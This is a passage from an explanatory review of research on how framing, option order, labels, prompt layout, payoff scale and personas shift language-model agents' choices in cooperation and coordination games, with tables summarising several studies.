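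This objection is weaker for the coordination games, where both ways of matching are equally good for the players. The next table shows averages calculated from the individual results of the 14 models that played both versions.

| Game | Outcome counted | Story only | Numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both cooperate | 50% | 3% |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag | 59% | 48% |
| Battle of the Sexes | Players match | 46% | 23% |
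| Coordination | Players match | 79% | 97% |

Removing the story raised the match rate in pure coordination games by 18 points. By comparison, the rate fell by about 8 points when Cobben and colleagues paired different models on the stories. One likely reason for the rise is that the two copies of a model no longer read accounts written from different points of view. Another is that models tend to take the first option, since shuffling the options lowered coordination in another of the team's tests.

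In the Battle of the Sexes, giving the models only the numbers had the opposite effect. The two players matched 23% of the time, less than half the rate coin tosses would produce, so they must have tended to choose different options, probably because each copy chose its own favourite. The stories must have given at least some of the models a reason to favour the same option.

The Stag Hunt average combines large changes in opposite directions. Without the story, Claude 4.5 Opus paired with itself reached the stag outcome in 90% of games, up from 70%, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84% to 22%. The Llama pairs also coordinated less often, reaching one of the two equilibria in only 53% of games without the story, compared with 92% with it. In the other 47% of games without the story, one copy hunted stag alone.

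Equilibrium play in the bare games also isn't always a sign of strategic reasoning. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, defected in every bare Prisoner's Dilemma. But it also failed every bare version of No Conflict, a game in which one action is best for both players whatever the other does, though it passed every story version. The simplest explanation is that it named the same letter each time, and that letter happened to be the equilibrium action in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

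These shifts are too large to be due to chance. When Cobben and colleagues ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of the stories, the overall scores varied by only about 1.6 points.

### What the models' reasoning suggests

Cobben and colleagues think that explicit payoffs push models towards more self-interested reasoning. To look for the causes of good and bad outcomes, they collected 12,255 reasoning traces (the working a model writes out before it answers) from four models and had another model label the considerations in each trace. Appeals to the player's own payoff were 27 percentage points less common in traces that led to the best joint outcome than in the rest. Appeals to everyone's total welfare were 21 points more common, and appeals to fairness 13 points. Two human annotators who labelled 60 of the traces found differences in the same directions.

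This supports their explanation only indirectly. The comparison is between good and bad outcomes, not between stories and numbers, so it doesn't show that adding numbers changed the reasoning. Some of the association also comes from the games, since maximising one's own payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma rules out the best joint outcome.

A different possibility is that models recognise a bare payoff table as a textbook exercise and give the textbook answer. In *Framing the Game*, Robinson and Burden (2025) tested models on stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. Some answers identified the game by name, but the choices in those answers varied with the story just as much as in the others. This counts against a simple version of the explanation, because recognising the game was not enough to make models defect, at least when the story was still there.

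### Which stories produce cooperation?

Research on this question began with much weaker models. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on four games in five social settings, with 300 runs of each combination. The settings were a diplomatic summit, a meeting of two chief executives, talks between companies on environmental policy, a conversation between colleagues competing for promotion, and a conversation between friends. The researchers put the setting in the system prompt and the payoffs in the user's message, much as a deployer might do.

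GPT-3.5's choices depended more on the setting than on the game, while GPT-4's depended more on the game. All three models cooperated more in the setting with friends, where GPT-4 cooperated in every game, including the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Lorè and Heydari's prompts changed the goal as well as the story. They told the chief executives to pursue the largest profit for their firm, and the friends to choose what was best for the friendship and their personal values. Both prompts measured success in points, so the payoffs look identical, but they stand for different things. A model that cooperates with a friend may just be following its instructions. The result is still relevant to deployers, because real system prompts also set goals along with the scene, but it isn't evidence about wording alone.

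GPT-4 mostly cooperated in the Stag Hunt whatever the setting, but this is weak evidence that a good model's choices in coordination games are stable, because the payoffs favored cooperation. Two cooperators got 10 points each, a lone cooperator got 2, a lone defector got 5 and two defectors got 3 each. If the partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2 + 8p points on average and defecting 3 + 2p, so cooperating is better whenever p is above one sixth. A setting would have to make the partner look very unreliable before defecting became the best reply.

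Later results don't show framing effects fading as models improve, although GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5 gave some reason to hope they would. Claude 4.5 Opus is far more capable than GPT-4, but removing the story took its joint cooperation from 98% to zero.

Five settings are too few to show which features of a story matter. Robinson and Burden therefore had Llama 3.3 70B write stories with the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied the topic, whether the world was real or imaginary, and whether the other player was an ally, an enemy or neither. They requested 100 stories for each combination. The stories described the outcomes without numbers. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then chose what to do.

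GPT-4o cooperated more often with allies (72% of the time) than with neutral players (61%) or enemies (44%). For some models, the story's topic mattered at least as much. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 75% of stories about 21st-century global politics but only 26% of stories about sport.

Other effects would have been hard to predict. On average, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time whether the story was set in the real world or an imaginary one. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, it cooperated 98% of the time in the real world and 37% in an imaginary one. Since the averages were equal, it must have cooperated more in the imaginary world in some other stories. A deployer who tested only the average effect of an imaginary setting would have missed these differences.

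The story also affected how often the three models agreed when given the same text. They all made the same choice in 88% of stories about allies in 21st-century global politics, but in only 43% of those set in the 20th century. Three models choosing by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. A high rate of agreement in one kind of story is therefore weak evidence that models will agree in another.

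Robinson and Burden predicted 70% to 74% of the choices correctly with a simple statistical model that used only the topic, the world, the relationship and the order of the options. This is better than guessing, but a deployer predicting another company's agent's choices this way would still be wrong more than a quarter of the time.

In *Words Matter*, Kořínek and Štekerová (2026) ran four models through a 25-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a neutral prompt, a positive one and one about hunger, keeping the payoffs the same. The positive prompt raised cooperation by 4 to 9 percentage points, and the hunger prompt raised it by as much as 80. Qwen3 and Llama 3.3 were very sensitive to the prompt, while Llama 3.2 barely reacted.

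In Wang and Zhang's vote, by contrast, the wording that emphasised the voter's own survival led almost every model to take the safe option and leave anyone who chose B to die. The two tasks differ in many other ways, and over 25 rounds cooperating may help a model avoid going hungry itself. But a deployer who knew only that the prompt mentioned survival couldn't have predicted the direction of either effect.

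### A rewrite that changed little

Not every rewrite has a large effect. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common project. The game multiplies the contributions by 1.6 and divides the result equally among the group, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping its own tokens. Players also choose between a group that can reward and punish its members and one that can't.

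To check their main results, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote the instructions as a story about a community project. Contributions became investments, and the two groups became the Accountable Group and the Independent Group. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.79 tokens on average, compared with 18.71 under the original instructions. The rewrite had more effect on o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. Its share of free-riding decisions (contributing 5 tokens or fewer) fell from 69.3% to 45.7%.

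Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that the phrasing didn't significantly change the models' core behaviour. This is convincing for Llama, but less so for o1-mini, whose free-riding fell by about a third. However, they ran the story version only once and the original five times, so the change in o1-mini might be ordinary variation between runs.

Llama 3.3 70B held steady here, although its choices changed a lot in Cobben and colleagues' bare games and in Robinson and Burden's stories. A model's sensitivity to framing evidently depends on the task as well as the model. Framing may have mattered less in the public goods game because both versions of the instructions spelled out the payoff rules in full. Llama was also already contributing 94% of its tokens, so a friendlier story could hardly raise the figure. From the second round on, players could see everyone's earlier contributions,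 which may have guided them more than the wording did. The agents exchanging the stock list would have no such record to follow.

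## Do changes that carry no meaning also change choices?

A new story can give a player a legitimate reason to choose differently. The story about the drug trial, for example, involved patients whom the payoffs left out. Such a reason is harder to find when a deployer reverses the order of the two options, changes their letters, breaks a paragraph into bullet points or states costs in pence instead of pounds. A player who reasons from the game alone would treat all these versions alike.

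In a pure matching game, the order and labels of the options can help players match by making one option stand out. The layout of a persona and the unit of the payoffs don't make either option stand out, so basing choices on them doesn't help a model match.

### The order of the options

Cobben and colleagues used their 180 coordination stories, in the version that states the payoffs as numbers, to test how much models rely on the order of the options. With the options in their default order, copies of the same model matched 85% of the time, averaged over 11 models. When the researchers randomised the order, the average fell by 10.5 points to 75%.

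If two copies of a model always pick the first of two options, they match every time when they see the options in the same order and never when they see them in opposite orders. If the order is randomized separately for each copy, they match half the time, which is no better than chance. Copies of a model that chooses by the content of the options would match equally often in all three cases.

Two deployers whose lists run in opposite orders would therefore match less often than the randomised average, which includes cases where the lists agree. If the lists agree half the time, the randomised match rate is the average of the rates for same and opposite orders, so the rate for opposite orders is the randomised rate minus the loss. The last column of the table uses this formula, which assumes that each copy's list is shuffled separately and that copies match equally often whichever order they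 share.

| Model | Default order | Random order | Opposite orders (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 91% | 87% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 83% | 73% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 89% | 75% | 61% |
| Qwen3 30B | 88% | 67% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 52% | 34% |
| Average of 11 models | 85% | 75% | 64% |

With the default order, Qwen3 30B looks almost as reliable as GPT-5.1. But Qwen3 30B and GPT-4o both tend to take the first option. If the two players saw the options in opposite orders, Qwen3 30B would probably match slightly less often than if both players chose by coin toss, and GPT-4o would match only about a third of the time.

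The drop in the match rate suggests that the two copies saw the options in different orders, as assumed, because copies that always chose the first option would still have matched if they had seen the same list. But a shared list could also have lowered the match rate if it put Beta first while the story still mentioned Alpha first, because the two cues would have favored different options.

GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet lost only 3 to 6 points, which Cobben and colleagues take as a sign that advanced models depend more on the content of the scenario. That is plausible, but Gemini 3 Pro lost 10 points, about as many as the much older Llama 3.3 70B.

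Taking the first option can also be a deliberate choice. In the story about two hospitals choosing a data standard, Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote in its reasoning that Alpha and Beta were equally good and looked for a focal point. It chose Alpha because Alpha came first in the alphabet and in the text, and it expected the other hospital's officer to reason the same way. This is sensible if both officers read similar text, but the model could not check that.

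Alphabetical order is the safer of Sonnet's two reasons because it depends on the names, so reversing the list doesn't change it. Two file-transfer agents that both followed the alphabet would choose CSV over JSON whatever order their prompts listed the formats in. But if one prompt called the CSV file a "spreadsheet export", that agent would choose JSON and the two would fail to match.

### The letters on the options

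Order and labels are easy to confuse because the first option on a list is usually A. In *Large language models are not robust multiple choice selectors* (2024), Zheng and colleagues found that reordering the options in exam questions changed models' answers. They traced this mainly to the letters, since models gave some letters more probability than others regardless of the answers attached to them. Those models are now several generations old, but the distinction still matters. In Cobben and colleagues' coordination games without stories, for example, the models could have matched as often as they did by favouring either the letter A or the first position.

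A bias towards a letter can become a convention for a whole population. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of model agents play a naming game. In each round, two agents each picked a letter from a list, gaining points if they matched and losing points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their own recent rounds and didn't know that they belonged to a larger group, but the populations still settled on a single letter. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they strongly preferred A before they had any history, and the population settled on A.

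A population could also favour one letter even when individual agents started out with no preference. This can happen if agents respond unevenly to experience, for example by being slightly quicker to drop one letter than another after a failed match. Over many meetings, a small difference like this can decide which letter the population favours. Testing single agents without a history would not reveal this difference.

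The agents exchanging the stock list meet only once, so they have just their starting preferences to guide them. Suppose that 90% of the time the model picks whichever option is labeled A. If both prompts label CSV as A, the agents match with probability 0.82. If one prompt labels CSV as A and the other labels JSON as A, the same bias lowers the probability to 0.18.

### The same persona as prose, a list or a table

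Deployers also lay out their system prompts differently. One might write the persona as a paragraph and another as bullet points. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, tested whether layout matters in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players got 3 points if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. The persona was a strategic participant who tries to maximise long-term payoff, looks for patterns to exploit in the opponent's behaviour and stays competitive. The researchers wrote it as prose, as a bulleted list and as a table.

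Two copies of a model with the same version of the persona played each other, with 30 runs for each layout. Changing the persona from prose to a list lowered cooperation by 76 percentage points for GPT-5.2, and by about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 for DeepSeek V3.2. The GPT-5.2 difference was significant at p < 0.001 in a two-sided Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the results in two groups.

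The researchers didn't adjust these p-values for the number of comparisons. In a follow-up, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) made that adjustment and found nearly the same main effect. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2% of rounds with the prose persona and 23.0% with the list, a gap of 75 percentage points (95% confidence interval 62 to 88). The next table shows how much cooperation changed in the follow-up relative to the prose persona, in percentage points.

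| Model | List | Table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −75.2 | −1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −77.7 | −14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −35.7 | −36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −1.3 | −7.7 |

The three versions don't use exactly the same words. In the prose version, staying competitive comes up at the end of a longer sentence, while the list has a separate line with the instruction to stay strategic and competitive. The list might therefore have made the model more competitive because of this emphasis rather than its layout.

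This explanation probably isn't enough for GPT-5.2. The table has almost the same phrases as the list, including the instruction to stay competitive, yet GPT-5.2 cooperated 74 points more often with the table than with the list, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 63 points more often. Gemini 2.5 Flash fits the explanation better, since it behaved almost the same with the list and the table but differently with the prose. So the same edit may have changed two models' choices for different reasons.

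DeepSeek was also less steady than its 1-point change suggests. It cooperated 7.7 points less often with the table than with the prose. When it played against simple programs instead of a copy of itself, switching from prose to list changed its cooperation rate by about 10 points on average.

Of these four programs, one always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random and one, called Tit-for-Tat, cooperated first and then copied the model's previous move. Switching from prose to list shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation by an average of 27 points against the programs, compared with 75 against a copy of itself. One likely reason is that copies can respond to each other, so an early defection may lead to more defections later. The prompt also described the programs as fixed policies but the copy as another model. For agents that meet only once, the 27-point figure may be the better guide,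 although neither experiment tested single-round games.

GPT-5.2's results with the table show that a single test can be misleading. When it played against a copy of itself, its cooperation rates with the prose and the table differed by only about 1 percentage point. Against the four programs, they differed by 59 percentage points on average. Against the program that always cooperated, GPT-5.2 earned 2 points more per round with the table than with the prose. This is the largest possible difference, because cooperating with this program earns 3 points and defecting earns 5. GPT-5.2 must therefore have defected in almost every round with the table and cooperated in almost every round with the prose.

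Other changes affected GPT-5.2 far less than switching between list and prose. In Ye and colleagues' follow-up, describing the choices as cooperating fairly or exploiting the other person raised its cooperation by 19 points, even though those words are obviously moral. Changing how the prompt displayed earlier rounds, as a table or as sentences and with or without summary statistics, shifted its cooperation by at most 6 points. A deployer therefore couldn't have predicted the size of an edit's effect from how meaningful the edit looked.

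The follow-up also tested layout in a task that, unlike a Prisoner's Dilemma, has no built-in incentive to defect. It simulated a social network of 100 agents over 15 rounds and gave each agent a short biography and a fixed opinion on AI regulation. This profile was in bullet points in one set of runs and in prose in another, and the researchers compared what the same agent did in the same round. With GPT-5.2, the agent took the same type of action, such as replying or reposting, 99.7% of the time, but responded to the same person only 55% of the time.

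When an agent chooses whom to answer, as when it chooses a file format, several options may be about equally good. But the 55% figure overstates the effect of layout, because even two runs with the same layout would not agree completely, and once two runs diverge, the agents see different posts. The two versions also differed in more than layout, since the bulleted one gave the agent's opinion as a number on a scale and the prose one gave it in words.

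In all the games between copies, both players had the same prompt layout, so these results don't show what happens when an agent prompted in prose plays one prompted in bullet points. In a repeated game, that outcome can't be predicted from the cooperation rates for the two layouts, because each agent would react to the other's moves.

### Payoffs in pounds or pence

In game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive number only changes the units, so it can't change which action pays more. The equilibria stay the same, and so does every choice between gambles. In the Stag Hunt with a threshold of two thirds, for example, making the payoffs 100 times larger changes the condition for hunting stag from 4p > 2 + p to 400p > 200 + 100p, and the threshold is still two thirds.

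In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) multiplied all the penalties in a game by the same number, a change predicted to have no effect on choices. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma as suspects under interrogation, whose goal was to keep their penalties as low as possible. Each suspect got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the cooperator 10. The researchers used ten multipliers, from 0.01 to 1,000, so the penalty for mutual cooperation ranged from 0.02 to 2,000.

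They tested five models at all ten scales, in five languages and with four combinations of personas, and repeated each setup ten times. This gave 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions. The table shows each model's lowest and highest average cooperation rate across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest | Highest | How cooperation changed as the numbers grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | Dipped at fractional scales, then recovered |
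| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | Fell slightly |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | Varied but stayed high |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | Rose, then levelled off |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | Rose steeply from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating |

Even if scale had no effect, the lowest and highest of ten averages would differ somewhat by chance. Han and colleagues therefore repeatedly shuffled the scale labels among the games and recalculated the gap between the lowest and highest averages. For every model, including Claude Haiku 4.5 (p = 0.0025), the real gap was larger than chance would readily produce.

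Cooperation rates were also negatively correlated in six of the ten pairs of models, meaning that one model tended to cooperate less at the scales where the other cooperated more. Averaging all five models therefore hides much of the effect. The pooled rate varied by only 15 points across the scales, while the individual rates of three of the five models varied by more.

The prediction of no effect holds only if the penalties alone determine the model's choices. A model might also have a fixed preference for cooperating, perhaps because of its persona or the interrogation story, neither of which changes with the scale. In a single round, cooperating adds 2 or 4 penalty points before scaling, depending on what the partner does. A fixed preference could outweigh those points when the numbers are tiny but not when they are huge, so cooperation should fall as the scale rises. Qwen3's slight decline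 is consistent with this. Cooperation rose with the scale for Grok and GPT-5.4 Nano, although over ten rounds larger penalties could also strengthen the incentive to keep the partner cooperating.

The form of the numbers may also matter. The largest changes came at or below the original scale, where many of the penalties are fractions. Models process text in chunks called tokens, and 0.06 breaks into tokens differently from 6 and is probably rarer as a payoff in the training text. Han and colleagues list this as a possible explanation. They also suggest that companies train their models differently, or that models reproduce a distorted version of how people react to high stakes. Their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. The size of the effect also depended on the persona and the language of the prompt.

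Defecting was always Option A in these games, so a bias towards the letter A or the first option could have lowered the measured cooperation rates, though it wouldn't by itself explain why the rates changed with the scale. Answers that the software couldn't interpret also counted as defections, but the researchers allowed at most 2% of decisions to be of this kind, far too few to account for Grok's 64-point range.

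In the stock list case, the supplier's prompt might state the cost of handling a file in pounds while the retailer's states it in pence. As a rough illustration, Grok's lowest and highest cooperation rates can stand in for the chances of choosing a particular one of two formats in a single meeting. Two agents would then choose the same format 60% of the time if both had the lowest rate, 84% if both had the highest, and only 31% if one had the lowest and the other the highest.

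Claude Haiku 4.5 was much less sensitive to the scale, but its choices were split almost evenly at every scale. By the same calculation, two of its agents would match only 50% to 53% of the time, whether each had the model's highest or lowest rate. Giving both agents the same units would therefore hardly help.

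## Does a persona move a model's choice in the direction it names?

A persona gives a model guidance on how to behave, unlike reversing two options or restating a cost in pence. Deployers write personas because they expect them to change the model's behavior. If models reliably followed their personas, the supplier could learn something useful about the retailer's agent just by asking what persona it had.

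Researchers have tested four kinds of persona. An attitude, such as "You are selfish", comes closest to naming the choice. A personality trait, such as agreeableness, describes a general tendency. A social role, such as industrialist or activist, leaves the model to infer what someone in that role would do. An identity label names only the model behind an agent, so it doesn't indicate any behaviour.

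### Selfish agents that cooperated more

In their payoff-scale experiment, Han and colleagues gave each agent a one-line attitude, which in English was either "You are cooperative." or "You are selfish." Agents didn't see their partner's line. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points, so a negative number means the selfish agents cooperated more.

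| Model | All penalties 1 or less | Some penalties above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22.2 | +20.7 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −13.5 | +1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −45.6 | +22.4 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91.1 | −67.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44.1 | −30.3 |

When the penalties were tiny, all five models cooperated more under the selfish persona. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini responded in the expected direction, and the persona made no clear difference to GPT-5.4 Nano. The change was abrupt, with the persona's effect on Gemini going from −58 to +12 when the largest penalty in the prompt rose from 1 to 2.5.

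Qwen and Grok cooperated more under the selfish persona at every scale. Averaged across scales, Qwen cooperated in 7% of decisions as a "cooperative" agent and 80% as a "selfish" one. A sixth model, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, cooperated more under the cooperative persona at every scale, by 55 to 71 percentage points. Two versions of Gemini Flash-Lite therefore responded differently to the personas when the penalties were small.

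If Qwen's averages were its chances of cooperating in a single meeting, two agents with the cooperative persona would make the same choice 87% of the time, and a pair with one of each persona would do so 24% of the time. The real games lasted ten rounds, so reactions to the partner could explain some of this difference. They probably explain little of it, because Qwen's next move depended far more on its own last move than on its partner's.

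Every agent had one persona or the other, so the experiment can't show how either compares with no persona. Qwen might cooperate about 80% of the time by default, in which case only the cooperative persona changed its behaviour.

### Why would "selfish" raise cooperation?

Han and colleagues think the story most likely explains Qwen's and Grok's results. The players are suspects under interrogation, and a "cooperative" suspect might cooperate with the interrogator instead of with the partner. The labels Option A and Option B don't show which choice counts as cooperating.

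The penalties allow another explanation. Here is what the first player receives at the original scale:

| | Partner picks A | Partner picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player picks A | 6 | 0 |
| Player picks B | 10 | 2 |

If the numbers are penalties, A is better for the player whatever the partner does, but both are better off if both pick B, so A is defecting and B is cooperating. If a model reads the numbers as rewards instead, B is better for the player whatever the partner does, but both are better off if both pick A. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the two options have swapped roles. A selfish agent that misread the numbers would therefore pick B, which the researchers counted as cooperation, while a cooperative one would pick A, which they counted as defection.

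The Arabic and Chinese prompts made this misreading easier, because they listed penalties but told the model to maximise its reward. If misreading caused the reversal, the reversal should be stronger in those two languages. This can't be checked from Han and colleagues' tables, which break the persona contrast down only by model and scale.

Misreading might also be more likely when all the numbers lie between 0 and 1, because such numbers often represent scores or probabilities of success, where more is better. That would fit the reversal in Claude and Gemini. The interrogation story alone can't explain the reversal, since the story was the same at every scale. But the misreading explanation is a conjecture, and it doesn't explain why the preview model never reversed.

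Han and colleagues also suggest that changing the size of the numbers may change how much weight a model gives them relative to the persona, which stays fixed. Differences in how developers train their models may explain why Qwen and Grok differ from the other models. How the fractions are written is probably not the main cause of the scale effect in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, because adding a decimal place changed its overall cooperation by about 1 point, compared with about 10 points for making the penalties ten times larger. However, this check didn't measure the two personas separately.

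The data are consistent with both explanations. Rewriting the penalties as points to win would test whether models misread them, and replacing the interrogation with a neutral story would test whether models were unsure whom to cooperate with.

### Traits and characters

Personality traits gave more predictable results, at least in one model. Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, tested the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used pairs of contrasting prompts to find a pattern in the model's internal activity that went with each trait. While the model played, they strengthened or weakened that pattern instead of writing the trait into the prompt.

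Mistral-Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. The table gives its median rates without steering and with steering towards agreeableness.

| Behaviour | Unsteered | Agreeable |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a partner that always defects | 0% | 44% |
| Cooperates once a random partner stops defecting | 0% | 75% |
| Defects after a random partner defects | 100% | 25% |
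| Announces one move and makes the other (selfish partner) | 70% | 10% |

All four changes are what one would expect from an agreeable person. Conscientiousness also made the model more honest, lowering the last figure to 20%. Two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years in prison than two unsteered ones. But players steered towards agreeableness or conscientiousness consistently received the longest individual sentences, because others could exploit them.

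These effects are large, but they come from one fairly small model and are weak evidence about prompted personas. A deployer that uses a model through another company's service usually can't alter the model's internal activity. The prompt also called the two actions "cooperate" and "defect", so the model didn't have to work out which one was agreeable.

For *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 Portuguese characters, each with a name, an age and a short history. They put these characters in the system prompt, as a deployer would. One is a car salesman who lives on commission and cares about his own earnings, and another is a teacher who always keeps her word. Four open models played the characters in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the choices called Split and Steal. Each player got 3 points if both split and 1 if both stole.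 If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

The partner was GPT-4.1 mini with no persona. The game lasted 15 rounds, and the players talked in European Portuguese before each choice. Across 160 sessions, both players split in about 74% of rounds. In fewer than 11% of rounds, one player stole while the other split.

The researchers used Claude Opus 4.6 to sort the characters into five groups by their Big Five traits. The prosocial and principled groups split most reliably, and the self-interested group stole more often, as their descriptions would suggest. But the "analytical" group was the least likely to reach a mutual split. It contained a detached, rational character and one who loves risk, and neither description mentions selfishness.

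This ranking is weak evidence. Leon and colleagues present the group differences in charts, without significance tests, and ran only eight sessions for each of the 20 characters, 160 in total. The groups are also loosely defined. The principled group includes a character who trains to win and always wants to be ahead, because she is disciplined.

The model mattered as well as the character. Phi-4 and Ministral 3B split in every round of most of their sessions, so their characters can't have made much difference. Google's two Gemma models varied more.

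### Roles in a climate game

A role indicates a choice less directly than a trait does, because the same role can support several choices. In *When Identity Overrides Incentives*, Manoranjan and Gaikwad (2026) tested roles in a four-player game. An industrialist pollutes or invests in clean production, a government regulates or doesn't, an environmental activist campaigns or stays quiet, and a citizen buys green products or cheap ones. Copies of one model play all four roles, and none sees the others' choices.

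In 41 of the researchers' 53 scenarios, all four players choosing the green action is an equilibrium. In the other 12, the equilibrium is for all four to choose the opposite, which the researchers call the tragedy of the commons. In one of these 12, a debt crisis, the industrialist gets at least 9.5 from polluting and at most 3 from clean production, whatever the others do.

They ran every scenario five times in each of four conditions, with personas on or off and payoffs shown or hidden. The models were Qwen2.5 7B and 32B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, all small by current standards.

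In the 12 polluting scenarios, groups with personas reached an equilibrium in only 4 runs, all among Qwen-7B's 60 runs with hidden payoffs. With personas off and payoffs shown, Qwen-7B reached one in 65% of runs and Qwen-32B in 90%. Llama and Mistral did not reach one in any condition.

Manoranjan and Gaikwad conclude that personas can override explicit incentives, but this describes the group outcome and doesn't mean that every agent ignored its payoffs. The tragedy outcome requires all four players to pollute, so one campaigning activist can prevent it even if the industrialist pollutes. When the agents had personas and could see the payoffs, all 240 runs in these scenarios ended with a mix of polluting and green choices, so some agents may have followed their payoffs while others followed their roles. For example, one Qwen-7B industrialist with a persona chose to pollute and cited its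 payoffs of 14 and 15.

When payoffs were hidden, groups were more likely to all choose the green action if the agents had personas. All four Llama agents chose it in 45% of runs with personas and 27% without, and all four Mistral agents in 58% and 22%. In the unanimous runs with personas, even the industrialist chose clean production, although the stories were written to make polluting profitable. The industrialist persona includes both a preference for profitability and a warning that scandals could bring harsh regulation, so it gives reasons for either choice.

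The 65% and 90% figures also need some caution. One appendix table lists every equilibrium in these scenarios as a tragedy, but another lists no tragedies for any model, so some of the equilibria may have been other combinations of actions.

In the 41 green scenarios, the groups reached an equilibrium in these shares of runs:

| Model | Personas on, payoffs hidden | Personas on, payoffs shown | Personas off, payoffs hidden | Personas off, payoffs shown |
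|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B | 89.3% | 74.6% | 96.1% | 16.6% |
| Qwen-7B | 95.6% | 97.6% | 95.6% | 52.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 90.2% | 98.0% | 50.2% |
| Llama-8B | 100% | 99.5% | 97.6% | 93.2% |

Removing the personas lowered Qwen-32B's rate from 74.6% to 16.6% when payoffs were shown, but raised it slightly, from 89.3% to 96.1%, when payoffs were hidden. Manoranjan and Gaikwad highlight the fall from 96.1% to 16.6%, which they attribute to removing personas and showing payoffs. But personas were off in both of those conditions, so this fall shows the effect of showing the payoffs. Llama stayed above 93% in every condition.

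Group rates also make the change in each agent look larger than it was. If the four agents choose independently and each takes the green action with probability q, all four take it with probability q⁴. A group rate of 74.6% then requires q to be about 93%, and a rate of 16.6% requires about 64%. As a rough guide, a 58-point fall for the group could come from a 29-point fall for each agent.

The missing personas may not account for all of this fall, because the prompt without them also told each agent to choose the best response to what it expected the others to do. It's also puzzling that Qwen-32B did so badly. If it had simply become better at following payoffs, seeing them should have helped it reach the green equilibrium.

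The researchers also tried seven wordings of the personas. Each scenario produced an average of 2.2 to 2.4 kinds of outcome across these wordings. But their significance test compares the models with one another, so it doesn't rule out ordinary variation between runs as the cause of these differences.

### Labels that name the model

An agent's name or message header may reveal which model it runs on, even if the deployer never meant this to affect its behaviour. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when agents can see their own and each other's model family, such as Gemma or Qwen.

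One of the two games, Leader Election, is a matching game with many players. Groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents, drawn from up to five model families, vote for a leader in each round. Each agent also sends its vote and a short message to two others of its choice. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least three quarters of the votes within 20 rounds. It can succeed with any leader, and no agent gains from having a leader from its own model family. In the other game, Exclusion, the agents repeatedly vote on whom to remove.

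The researchers looked for factions by recording how often an agent's next vote matched the vote another agent had just sent it. They used these records to find clusters of agents that tended to agree, then scored how closely the clusters matched the labels. A score near 0 means no relation, and 1 means a perfect match. The table gives the range of scores across group sizes and compositions.

| Labels the agents saw | Leader Election | Exclusion |
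|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02 to 0.08 | 0.02 to 0.08 |
| True model families | 0.24 to 0.53 | 0.55 to 0.76 |
| Shuffled model families | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.55 to 0.69 |

With shuffled labels, an agent running on Qwen might see itself listed as Gemma. Factions still formed around the labels, so similarities in how related models write or reason can't fully explain them. Factions also formed when the researchers replaced the family names with colours, so the reputations of particular models aren't needed to explain them.

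The labels made coordination harder. In the two games, groups with true labels took 30% more rounds on average and generated 55% more text. Their success rate was 81%, compared with 96% for groups without labels. The drop in success was greater in larger groups. In Exclusion, labelled groups succeeded 89% as often as unlabelled ones with 9 agents, and 61% as often with 12.

Bacharach's wine bottle example suggests a reason. A family label gives the agents a new way to sort the candidates, but if there are three families of three, it doesn't make any one candidate stand out. Agents in each family may settle on different leaders. A label that only one agent had might help a group agree, but every family in these experiments had at least two members.

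### Why did personas matter less in an allocation game?

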